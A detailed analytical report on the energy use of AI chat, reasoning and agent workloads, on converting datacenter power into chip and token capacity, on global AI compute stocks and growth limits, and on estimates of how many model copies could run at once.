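Google's accelerators used 58 percent of the energy in its full count. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh for the same median prompt, less than half the full figure, by counting only the accelerators in the 10 percent of datacenters where prompts used the least energy.

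Luo and colleagues found a similar gap inside a single server. The GPUs drew 55 to 59 percent of its power, and the rest went to processors, fans, power conversion and other parts. Those measurements cover only the server and exclude the building's cooling. For whole AI datacenters, Ostrovsky says less than half of the power goes to the chips.

Published rankings can hide this difference. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a hardware benchmark that reports throughput per megawatt but counts only the power used by the accelerators and their memory. Multiplying a site's total power by such a figure would overestimate the site's output at least twofold. The benchmark's throughput also includes input tokens, even cached ones. For the median coding request that SemiAnalysis recorded, counting both input and output tokens would make energy per token about 320 times lower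 than counting output tokens alone.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so each query uses more tokens. Oviedo and colleagues modelled queries with a median output of 5,000 tokens, compared with 300 for ordinary chat, and estimated a median of 3.9 Wh per query. They expect this to be too low for very long outputs, because they modelled throughput as constant while the cache grows. Their comparison also includes a measurement from the ML.ENERGY benchmark, in which the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 7.45 Wh on Nvidia's B200 chips, counting only the GPUs, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens.

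Bahi gives a reference value of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study, so it is less certain than the value for chat. That modelling study is also the source of the 33.8 Wh that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses for a long prompt to GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, reasoning increased the number of tokens by 75 percent and changed the energy per token by less than 1 percent. With reasoning on, each problem took 10,506 tokens and 87 Wh, but the server was working on only one problem at a time. When fully loaded, the server uses 0.92 joules per token, so the same number of tokens would take 2.7 Wh. A service that answers many users at once should come much closer to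 the lower figure.

More reasoning also brings diminishing returns for the energy used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports tests that capped reasoning at 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The 1,024-token cap gave the best accuracy for every model and benchmark, but it never gave the most correct answers per joule.

### Energy per agent task

An agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one request, and the model rereads the context each time. Quartz reports a Stanford study in which agents' coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or simple questions about code. Token use differed by up to a factor of 30 between runs of the same task. Converting these counts to energy requires knowing how many of the tokens came from the cache.

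Two heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have estimated its energy use from their own logs. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that his median session involved 24 requests and 592,439 tokens, and estimated that it used 41 Wh. On a median working day, with two or three agents running at a time, he used about 1,300 Wh. Hausfather (2026), in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, counted 3.2 billion tokens over eight weeks, from 1,138 prompts that set off more than 14,000 model calls. He estimated the total at 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh per day.

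The token counts in both cases are exact, apart from possible mistakes in reading the logs. Hausfather warns that adding up every line gives about 2.2 times the true count. The energy is much less certain, and Couch calls his estimate "napkin math". He started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 input tokens, then assumed that each kind of token uses energy in proportion to Anthropic's price for it. This gave 1,950 Wh per million tokens for output, 390 for new input and 39 for cached input.

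The most important assumption is how much energy a cached token uses compared with a normal input token. About 96 percent of Hausfather's tokens came from the cache, and at Couch's rates they would account for roughly 60 percent of the energy. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, but the energy ratio may differ from the price ratio. Hausfather tried values from 1 to 25 percent, which is the main reason his estimate ranges from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. Even at the bottom of that range, applying Google's median of 0.24 Wh to his prompts would understate his energy use 250-fold.

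Couch also checked his estimate against Anthropic's size. At his rate of energy use per dollar, Anthropic would use 85 megawatts for inference, given its revenue of about $10 billion a year. Josh You, who made Epoch AI's ChatGPT estimate, thought the real figure was above 80 megawatts. That makes Couch's estimate plausible, but 80 megawatts is only a lower bound, so the true energy use could be much higher.

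Luo and colleagues directly measured the energy an agent used while attempting 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The average was 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, per task. At the server's average power of 1,406 watts, a task lasted about 35 minutes. GPU power fell from about 800 watts to 150 whenever the agent ran a command or a test, but the CPUs stayed busy, so the server kept drawing much of its power while producing no tokens.

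Each output token took 58 joules, 63 times as much as in the fully loaded chat test. Most of this gap comes from giving one agent a whole server. The agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, which would take only 13 Wh at the chat test's 0.92 joules per token. A real service would need more because agents have longer contexts than the chats in the test. Commercial models are also probably much larger than this one. The 830 Wh measurement is therefore reliable for this server but is a poor guide to what Anthropic or OpenAI uses for a similar task. According to Bahi, no provider has published measurements for a leading closed agent.

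Failed attempts use energy too. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a measure by Panigrahy and Tyagi called energy per successful goal, which divides the energy of all attempts by the number of goals achieved. If half of the runs on Luo's server had produced a working fix, each fix would have taken 1,660 Wh.

Using several agents can raise energy use further. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared arrangements on software tasks and three kinds of hardware. A model without an agent loop used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and a team of agents did not use the least in any of them.

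### Comparison with a person

Over an eight-hour working day, a brain at 20 watts uses 160 Wh and the whole body at 100 watts uses 800 Wh. Dividing the energy an AI system uses on a task by either power gives a break-even time. If a person would need longer than this to do the same work, the AI system uses less energy.

| Work | Energy | Break-even time for the brain | Break-even time for the body |
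|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer (Google's median) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Long reasoning answer (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.9 Wh | 12 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Prompt to a coding agent (Hausfather) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Software bug, one agent on a server (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | 42 hours | 8.3 hours |

A chat answer of a few paragraphs clearly uses less energy than a human writer, who would need several minutes. For agents, the comparison depends on the task. One of Hausfather's prompts uses about as much energy as a brain does in a working day, so it saves energy if it replaces two days of data analysis but not if it replaces ten minutes. Compared with the whole body's energy use, the break-even time ranges from 36 minutes to almost three hours because of the uncertainty in his estimate alone.

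The AI figures exclude the energy used for training, and the human figures exclude the energy used for the office, commuting and producing food. A person's body also keeps using 100 watts while an agent works, so giving the agent a task increases total energy use unless the person does something else useful in that time.

### Why total use can still rise

Total energy is the energy per answer times the number of answers, and both are changing quickly. By Bahi's reference values, one coding agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a chat answer. If someone replaced every chat question with an agent task, their energy use would still be about 13 times as high as before, even after a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

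A small change in the mix of queries can greatly increase a service's energy use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day need about 0.7 gigawatt-hours, and that this rises to 1.7 if a tenth of them become long reasoning queries. Modest efficiency improvements would bring the total back down to 0.8, still slightly above the original figure even though every kind of query would use less energy.

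Greater efficiency can increase use, because cheaper tokens make longer reasoning and more agents affordable. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when use grows enough to cancel the whole saving. Hausfather thinks this is already happening, because AI chips have become about 150 times as energy-efficient since 2016 while AI's total energy use has kept growing. These trends alone don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since the models also became more capable and attracted more users.

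Oviedo and colleagues are more optimistic, and point to earlier forecasts that failed. One 1999 forecast was that the internet would use half of US electricity by 2010, but datacenters peaked at around 2 percent because equipment became more efficient as traffic grew. Whether AI follows the same course depends largely on how much work people give to agents, and the energy figures for agents are still the least reliable.

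## Turning datacenter power into chips and inference capacity

The energy of an answer is a figure for one request. A datacenter operator starts instead from a fixed supply of power and has to work out how much hardware it can run:

accelerators = site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per rack × accelerators per rack

At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 1 gigawatt delivers about 833 megawatts to its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server power of Nvidia's GB300 at 1,944 watts per chip, or 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72:

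833,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 5,950 racks

5,950 racks × 72 ≈ 430,000 accelerators

This result is a little high, because a datacenter also has to power network switches, storage and other machines outside the racks. Epoch AI's central estimate adds 14 percent for these, which lowers the result to about 5,200 racks and 376,000 accelerators. Its range runs from no allowance, which gives 430,000 accelerators, to 35 percent, which gives 318,000. Cooling affects the result about as much. At a PUE of 1.7, the top of the range Epoch AI considers, the same gigawatt would run only 265,000 accelerators.

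Dividing a site's power by the rated power of the chip alone gives far too many chips. The GB200, the GB300's predecessor, is rated at 1,200 watts, so this method gives 833,000 chips per gigawatt, more than twice the true number.

A rack serving Kimi K2.6 produces 400,000 output tokens per second from short prompts, so 5,200 racks produce about 2 billion. With uncached prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same racks produce about 52 million tokens per second, or about 146 million if 95 percent of each prompt is cached. These figures are for GB200 racks, so newer GB300 racks should do somewhat better. The choice of workload changes total throughput by a factor of 40, far more than any reasonable uncertainty about PUE or overhead would.

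### Why a megawatt buys different amounts of compute

The formula works for a real site only if it uses figures for the chips installed there. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for compute per megawatt of IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment.

| Hardware | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (Hopper generation) | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
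| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google's recent TPUs | varies | varies | 1,009 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |

The New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and 700,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. It runs on Trainium2, which provides 754 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 700,000 H100e need about 930 megawatts, so the site's 1,100 megawatts imply a PUE of 1.18, which is ordinary. The GB300 calculation would give about 1.05 million H100e for the site, 50% more than Epoch's figure.

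OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for its whole fleet at the end of 2025. That would be 1.3 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper, or 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which is decent support for the estimate because the two methods share few inputs.

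OpenAI did not say whether its 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other site overhead. Epoch AI thinks the figure is very probably IT power alone, and gives a 10 percent chance that it includes the overhead. New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts includes it. Dividing H100 equivalents by the published power gives 916 per megawatt for OpenAI and 636 for New Carlisle. Measuring both by IT power removes about two-fifths of that gap, and differences between the chips account for the rest.

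Colossus 2, which xAI (now part of SpaceX) built in Tennessee, is the world's largest AI datacenter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put it at about 946 megawatts, less than the 1.1 gigawatts given for New Carlisle, so the two figures can't both be operating power under the same definition. If 946 megawatts is the site's total power and the chips are Blackwells, the formula gives about 900,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceX was aiming for 1.4 million. Reaching that with the same chips would take nearly 1.5 gigawatts.

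### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI adds up AI chip sales using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* first published the total in January 2026, at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that these chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only the chips' rated power and estimates that a datacenter draws roughly twice that in total, so the datacenters would need about 20 gigawatts.

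As of May, Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Sold chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running at the end of the year if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The count also leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirements matter little to the total because most of the stock is less than two years old.

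*Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives the usual estimate of growth, 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But in October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That computing power had grown about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. The average since 2022 includes this jump, so it is a poor basis for forecasts from 2026 onwards. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

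Chip sales can still jump from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the quarter before. The total computing power shipped grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are faster. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

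### The Inference Performance Index

These totals are in H100e, which measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic, but agents with long contexts depend at least as much on memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a measure meant to account for this, the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and whether a chip can calculate with numbers of fewer bits.

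By this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 provided 50 percent of the arithmetic but 73 percent of the agentic capacity. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 equals eight H200s for this work, although it has about two and a half times the 8-bit arithmetic of one H200.

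A factor of eight may seem odd when the GB300 has just twice the H200's memory. Part of the explanation is the size of the group in which the chips work. An ordinary server of eight H200s has about 1.1 TB of memory, and Kimi K2.6's weights take up 0.5 TB of it at 4 bits. At 262,000 tokens, each session's cache takes about 9 GB, so the rest holds 68 sessions, or 8.6 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB and also needs to store the weights only once. It has room for about 2,200 sessions, or 31 per chip. Doubling the memory per chip has made room for 3.6 times as many sessions, because 72 chips now share a burden that eight had to carry. Faster memory, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic can account for the remainder. (This sketch counts storage only and is much simpler than Epoch AI's model.)

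When Epoch AI checked the index against real runs of Kimi K3 on the GB300, measured throughput was about half of what the index predicted. The index estimates what the hardware could do, without accounting for immature software or how well a particular model suits a chip. Kimi K3 is a hard case on both counts. Moonshot AI released it only in July 2026, and programmers need time to tune software for its new attention design and its router, which sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Serving agents also involves work outside the chip. SemiAnalysis points out that operators have to send each conversation to the machines that already hold its cache, or move the cache between machines quickly.

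Misestimating capacity by a factor of two doesn't necessarily change the estimated growth rate. If every chip achieved half its modelled throughput, capacity would still have grown 4.6-fold. The growth figure would be too high if new chips fall further short of their modelled throughput than old ones. This is plausible, since engineers have had years to tune software for the H200.

Nvidia claims a bigger gain, with GB300 racks supporting up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. That result comes from AA-AgentPerf, an Artificial Analysis benchmark that counts how many agents a system can sustain at a required speed. Epoch AI's factor of eight per chip comes to about five per megawatt of IT power, because a GB300 uses about 50% more power. The two tests differ in model, context length and required speed. Nvidia's "up to" figure also reflects the setting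 most favorable to it, so the lower figure is safer for planning.

Growth at 4.6 times a year is unlikely to last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the total stock was growing faster than quarterly sales. The gain from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. Epoch AI's model gives a gain of only 2.2 times from the GB300 to its successor, the VR200.

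### Who has the chips, and what they do with them

The five frontier developers with the most compute use less of this stock than one might expect. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are below, each with its share of the 16 million H100e that were probably running by then.

| Developer | H100e | 90 percent interval | Share of the running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
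| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had about 38 percent, or about half if we assume the longer installation delay. The figures for Google and Meta are partly guesswork, because neither company reports how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as corporate users of Gemini, and Meta uses perhaps half of its chips to select posts and advertisements. Anthropic's power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors, so the source is not neutral.

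The leading AI companies' share of the world's compute is rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In May, Epoch AI calculated that if two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

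Developers use much of their own fleet for research rather than for serving users. OpenAI split its fleet evenly between the two in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100e for users. In 2024 the research share was higher, and most of the fleet went to experiments, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. A company that stopped all research could therefore quickly about double its serving capacity, but it would no longer be developing a successor to its current model.

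### Token supply and token demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world could produce with the number people want. To estimate supply, it assumed that all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000, served only Kimi K2.6. Those racks made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

It estimated demand from several proxies. Google had said it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures include input tokens, which presumably make up most of the total, while the supply estimates include only output tokens. The last column below converts the 5 billion to output tokens using the ratio of input to output for each kind of request.

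| Input and output tokens | Possible output, tokens per second | Worldwide traffic as output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million |

On this conversion, the Blackwell racks alone could have carried the world's traffic 13 to 36 times over.

Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that a shortage was probably close, because traffic was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. It also tested a higher estimate of demand, based on heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to about a million output tokens per person each working day. Some of Apple's engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, which buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use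 AI daily used tokens at those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion per second. There would be enough capacity to meet that demand if prompts were short, but with prompts of 128,000 tokens, capacity might cover only an eighth of it.

The long-context figure is too pessimistic for agents, since a rack's output nearly triples when most of each prompt is cached. The demand proxy is also an upper estimate, since it applies the usage habits of staff at two very rich companies to every engineer. At the growth rates Epoch AI used, recorded traffic would fill the racks in two to three and a half years.

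Yet there were signs of scarcity in 2026. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent. The most likely explanation is that developers were using much of the hardware for research instead of serving customers, and that the models people pay most for are larger than Kimi K2.6. Token counts also leave out a model's price and what smaller models can do, both of which affect demand for it.

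### What could limit growth before 2030

Suppose that computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and that chips go on gaining 40 percent a year in energy efficiency. Power then has to grow about 1.8-fold a year. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 need roughly 27 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.2, so by the end of 2030 the total would be

27 GW × (2.5 ÷ 1.4)⁵ ≈ 490 GW.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that the world's datacenters used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected about 945 for 2030. The 2030 figure averages 108 gigawatts over the year, including datacenters not used for AI. Even if chips ran at half load, the compute trend would need more than twice that. Either growth in compute slows well before 2030 or the IEA's projection is much too low.

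The best argument that power will slow the AI buildout is that grid connections take longer to get than chips. A company can order chips and get them in about a year. According to the IEA, a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and about a fifth of planned datacenter projects risked delay because of strain on the grid. Spending more money doesn't shorten these waits much when every developer is in the same queue for transformers and grid connections. Artificial Analysis describes AI as increasingly constrained by available power, and reports capacity per megawatt for this reason.

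However, developers have so far found the power they need. The record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI went from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years. Electricity is also a small part of the cost. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion to build, while the electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost about $770 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. Its operator could pay three times the going rate for on-site generation and still spend far less on electricity than on chips. Newer chips can also increase capacity on the same power supply. If Epoch AI's index is right, replacing H200s with GB300s gives about five times the agentic capacity.

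Capital explains the recent pace better than power does. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year:

1.49 × 1.70 ≈ 2.5

This matches the observed growth in the computing power of new chips. The match shows what continued growth would cost, though it doesn't prove that money was the limit, since companies might have spent more if they could have found more chips or power. Total spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and Epoch AI notes that it already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, the capacity added in 2030 alone would cost nearly $7 trillion in the 490-gigawatt scenario. Only a large effect of AI on the economy could pay for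 that. Such an effect can't be ruled out, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Chip production and memory are harder to judge from outside. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and each generation of chips needs more of it. An H100 has 80 GB and a GB300 has 288 GB, so a 1-gigawatt site filled with GB300s needs more than 100 million GB. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than arithmetic capacity at 3.4-fold, which suggests that memory had not yet limited chip sales. A memory shortage would matter more than a shortage of arithmetic capacity, because long-running agents are the workload that needs memory most.

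Power seems most likely to be a local, near-term constraint that determines where developers build and delays particular sites by a year or two. Through 2030 as a whole, capital looks like the tighter limit. But if revenue keeps growing at roughly its 2026 rate, developers could afford the 490 gigawatts, and the grid would become the main obstacle.

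## Counting how many copies can run at once

The number of copies a site can run is its total output in tokens per second divided by the speed of one copy. For years almost nobody outside the AI companies could estimate that output directly, so forecasters worked from training compute, the computing rate of a human brain, or the speed of the chips' memory. Benchmarks that count agents on real hardware arrived only in 2026. Estimates range from about 100,000 to 1.9 billion copies, mostly because they assume very different numbers of chips and define a copy differently.

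### Reusing the training cluster

A developer that has just trained a model has a cluster that processed that model's training text at a known rate. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and inference takes 2. If the chips work equally hard at both jobs, the cluster can process three times its training tokens in the same period:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (length of the run in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

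The number of parameters cancels out, and so does the number of chips. For 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, the cluster's output is

3 × (15 × 10¹²) ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5.2 million tokens per second,

or about 520,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this reasoning to estimate that 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run at once, assuming a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, assuming each generation would have ten times the parameters and training text of the last. Only the extra text raises the count, because a larger model also takes more compute to run.

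Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was more optimistic, suggesting perhaps 100 million human-equivalents in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumed that the cost of producing a token with a frontier model would stay about the same, because better designs had so far offset the growth in model size. For example, GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. With 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, Davidson's assumption multiplies the number of copies by 100, while Aschenbrenner's multiplies it by 10,000.

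The speed of 10 tokens per second is also a choice. It is close to Davidson's deliberately high estimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks in a second. Aschenbrenner puts a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute, and at that speed the example cluster runs 3.1 million copies. Amodei's figure of a page every 20 seconds is about 33 tokens per second for a 500-word page, and at that speed the cluster runs only 160,000. To run a million copies at Amodei's speed, the developer would have to train on about 96 trillion tokens in 100 days. Frontier models reportedly train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so Amodei's "millions of instances" is near the top of what this method supports.

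The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that utilisation is equal in training and inference. At 40 percent of its 8-bit peak, an ordinary rate for training, the rack of 72 GB200 chips that serves Kimi K2.6 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Kimi K2.6 needs 2 FLOP per token for each of its 32 billion active parameters, so the rack should produce 2.25 million tokens per second. Epoch AI's fitted model gives 400,000 tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens. For agents with 128,000 tokens of mostly cached context, the figure is about 28,000.

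The method's estimate is therefore about 6 times too high for short prompts and 80 times too high for agents. If the cluster in the example had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory, it could run 93,000 copies on short prompts or 6,500 as agents, rather than 520,000. Much of the gap for short prompts arises because the formula ignores input tokens, and the chips process eight of them for every output token. With long contexts, the chips spend most of their time reading caches.

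Sparse models cause further errors because only some of their parameters are active for each token. An analyst who knows a training run's total FLOP but not its token count has to divide by the parameter count. Unofficial reports put GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters, with perhaps a tenth of them active for each token. Assuming a 100-day run, its cluster could serve 69,000 copies at 10 tokens per second if all the parameters were active and 690,000 if a tenth were.

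The other error is leaving out the memory that a model's weights occupy. Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters and 13 billion active, gets the same count as a 13-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same text. At one byte per parameter, Trinity Large's weights fill 400 of the 640 GB on a server of eight H100s, which leaves far less room for caches than the dense model's 13 GB.

Counting only one cluster, on the other hand, underestimates how many copies could run. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, so the company could run more copies by interrupting its other research. A developer whose model could do skilled remote work could also outbid most other customers for rented chips, and might then run copies on a large share of the world's stock.

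Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known claim of this kind in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wrote that whoever created the first human-level AI system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He based this on the total computation of a training run, while Davidson used the rate of computation.

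The amount of training compute that Karnofsky's claim requires depends on how much compute each copy needs. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running 300 million copies for a year takes about 10³¹ FLOP, roughly 19,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Grok 4's training compute could run about 16,000 such copies for a year. Karnofsky was describing a much larger future system, so his number can't be applied to any existing model.

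### Dividing computing power by a brain's

The same division works for a stock of chips:

copies = FLOP/s available ÷ FLOP/s of one brain

A cluster that performs 10²⁷ FLOP in a 100-day run averages 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If each brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run, the cluster could run about 116,000 copies at once. Epoch AI in 2024 thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. A cluster that completed that run in 100 days could run about 23 million copies.

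Carlsmith's preferred range for the brain's compute extends a factor of 100 either way from his central estimate, so the 116,000 could be anything from about 1,200 to 12 million. At 40 percent utilisation, the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which total 20 million H100e, would support 16 million brains on the central compute estimate, 160,000 on the high one and 1.6 billion on the low one.

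The brain comparison needs no details of a model, so it can be used for systems that nobody has built, but it doesn't describe any actual system. Kimi K2.6 writing at 35 tokens per second uses about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s on its output, less than 1/400 of the central brain figure. A chip can therefore run many more copies of Kimi K2.6 than the brain comparison suggests, though the model can't do everything a person can.

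The brain-based compute estimate suits people who expect human-level AI to have a different design, because its computing needs can't be inferred from current models. People who expect an improved language model have little reason to use the estimate. Either way, dividing total compute by the compute each copy needs leaves out memory, which limits the number of agents before arithmetic capacity does.

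### Dividing memory bandwidth by what a copy reads

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, starts from memory. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. It covers a leading company that uses copies of its own models to automate its research. For a group of chips that share one set of weights,

speed of each copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of the weights + copies × cache of one copy).

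The most copies that fit is the memory left over after loading the weights, divided by the cache of one copy.

Dean supposes that the company designs its own inference chip for 2027, with 17.8 TB of high-bandwidth memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at 4 bits each. After a reserve of 1.8 TB, 11 TB remains for caches, enough by Dean's calculation for 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens. For every token, the chip reads about 16 TB:

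720 TB/s ÷ 16 TB ≈ 45 tokens per second for each copy

A thousand such chips run 440,000 copies. To maximize speed, Dean spreads each model over ten chips and gives it only ten users. The same thousand chips then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

The forecast has the company running about 1 million copies by the end of 2027, each at 500 words per second, 50 times the speed Dean assumes for human thought. This takes 6 percent of the company's compute. Dean's averages for the last quarter are lower, at 600,000 copies and 430 tokens per second. In the forecast, the model has also shrunk to 2 trillion parameters while becoming superintelligent, an assumption taken from the scenario. The company could physically run more copies, but Dean stops at 6 percent because more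 automated researchers would be short of chips for their experiments.

The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the cache. Dean's imagined model has 250 layers and a width of 50,000. Storing full keys and values for 20,000 tokens would take 250 GB at 4 bits per number, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip. Fitting 440 would require compressing the cache tenfold, which is reasonable to expect, since Kimi K2.6 compresses its own by considerably more.

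The speeds are harder to defend. Dean's division assumes that systems use their full bandwidth, but Epoch AI found from a fit to real test runs that they achieve about 30 percent of it. Epoch AI also found a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per decoding step, but 500 words per second allows only 1.5 milliseconds per token. Even speculative decoding that yields three tokens per step would miss that target. Dean acknowledged leaving out some communication delays but was fairly confident that they wouldn't change the results much.

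Dean's hypothetical chip looks less unusual than it did in 2025, because a GB300 rack, with 20.7 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth, does roughly the same job. About 12,500 racks would match the bandwidth that Dean assigns to automated researchers at the end of 2027, and Nvidia had already sold 21,000 by the end of 2025. But 12,500 racks amount to about 2.3 million H100e, which would be 15 percent of the forecast company's fleet instead of 6 percent.

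Other inputs can now be compared with events:

| Input | Dean's forecast | Reported since |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Power needed for that stock | 15 GW | About 27 GW for all chips sold |
| Leading company's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | OpenAI grew about fourfold to 1.74 million, an average of roughly 0.9 million |
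| Leading company's training run of July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Largest known run 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
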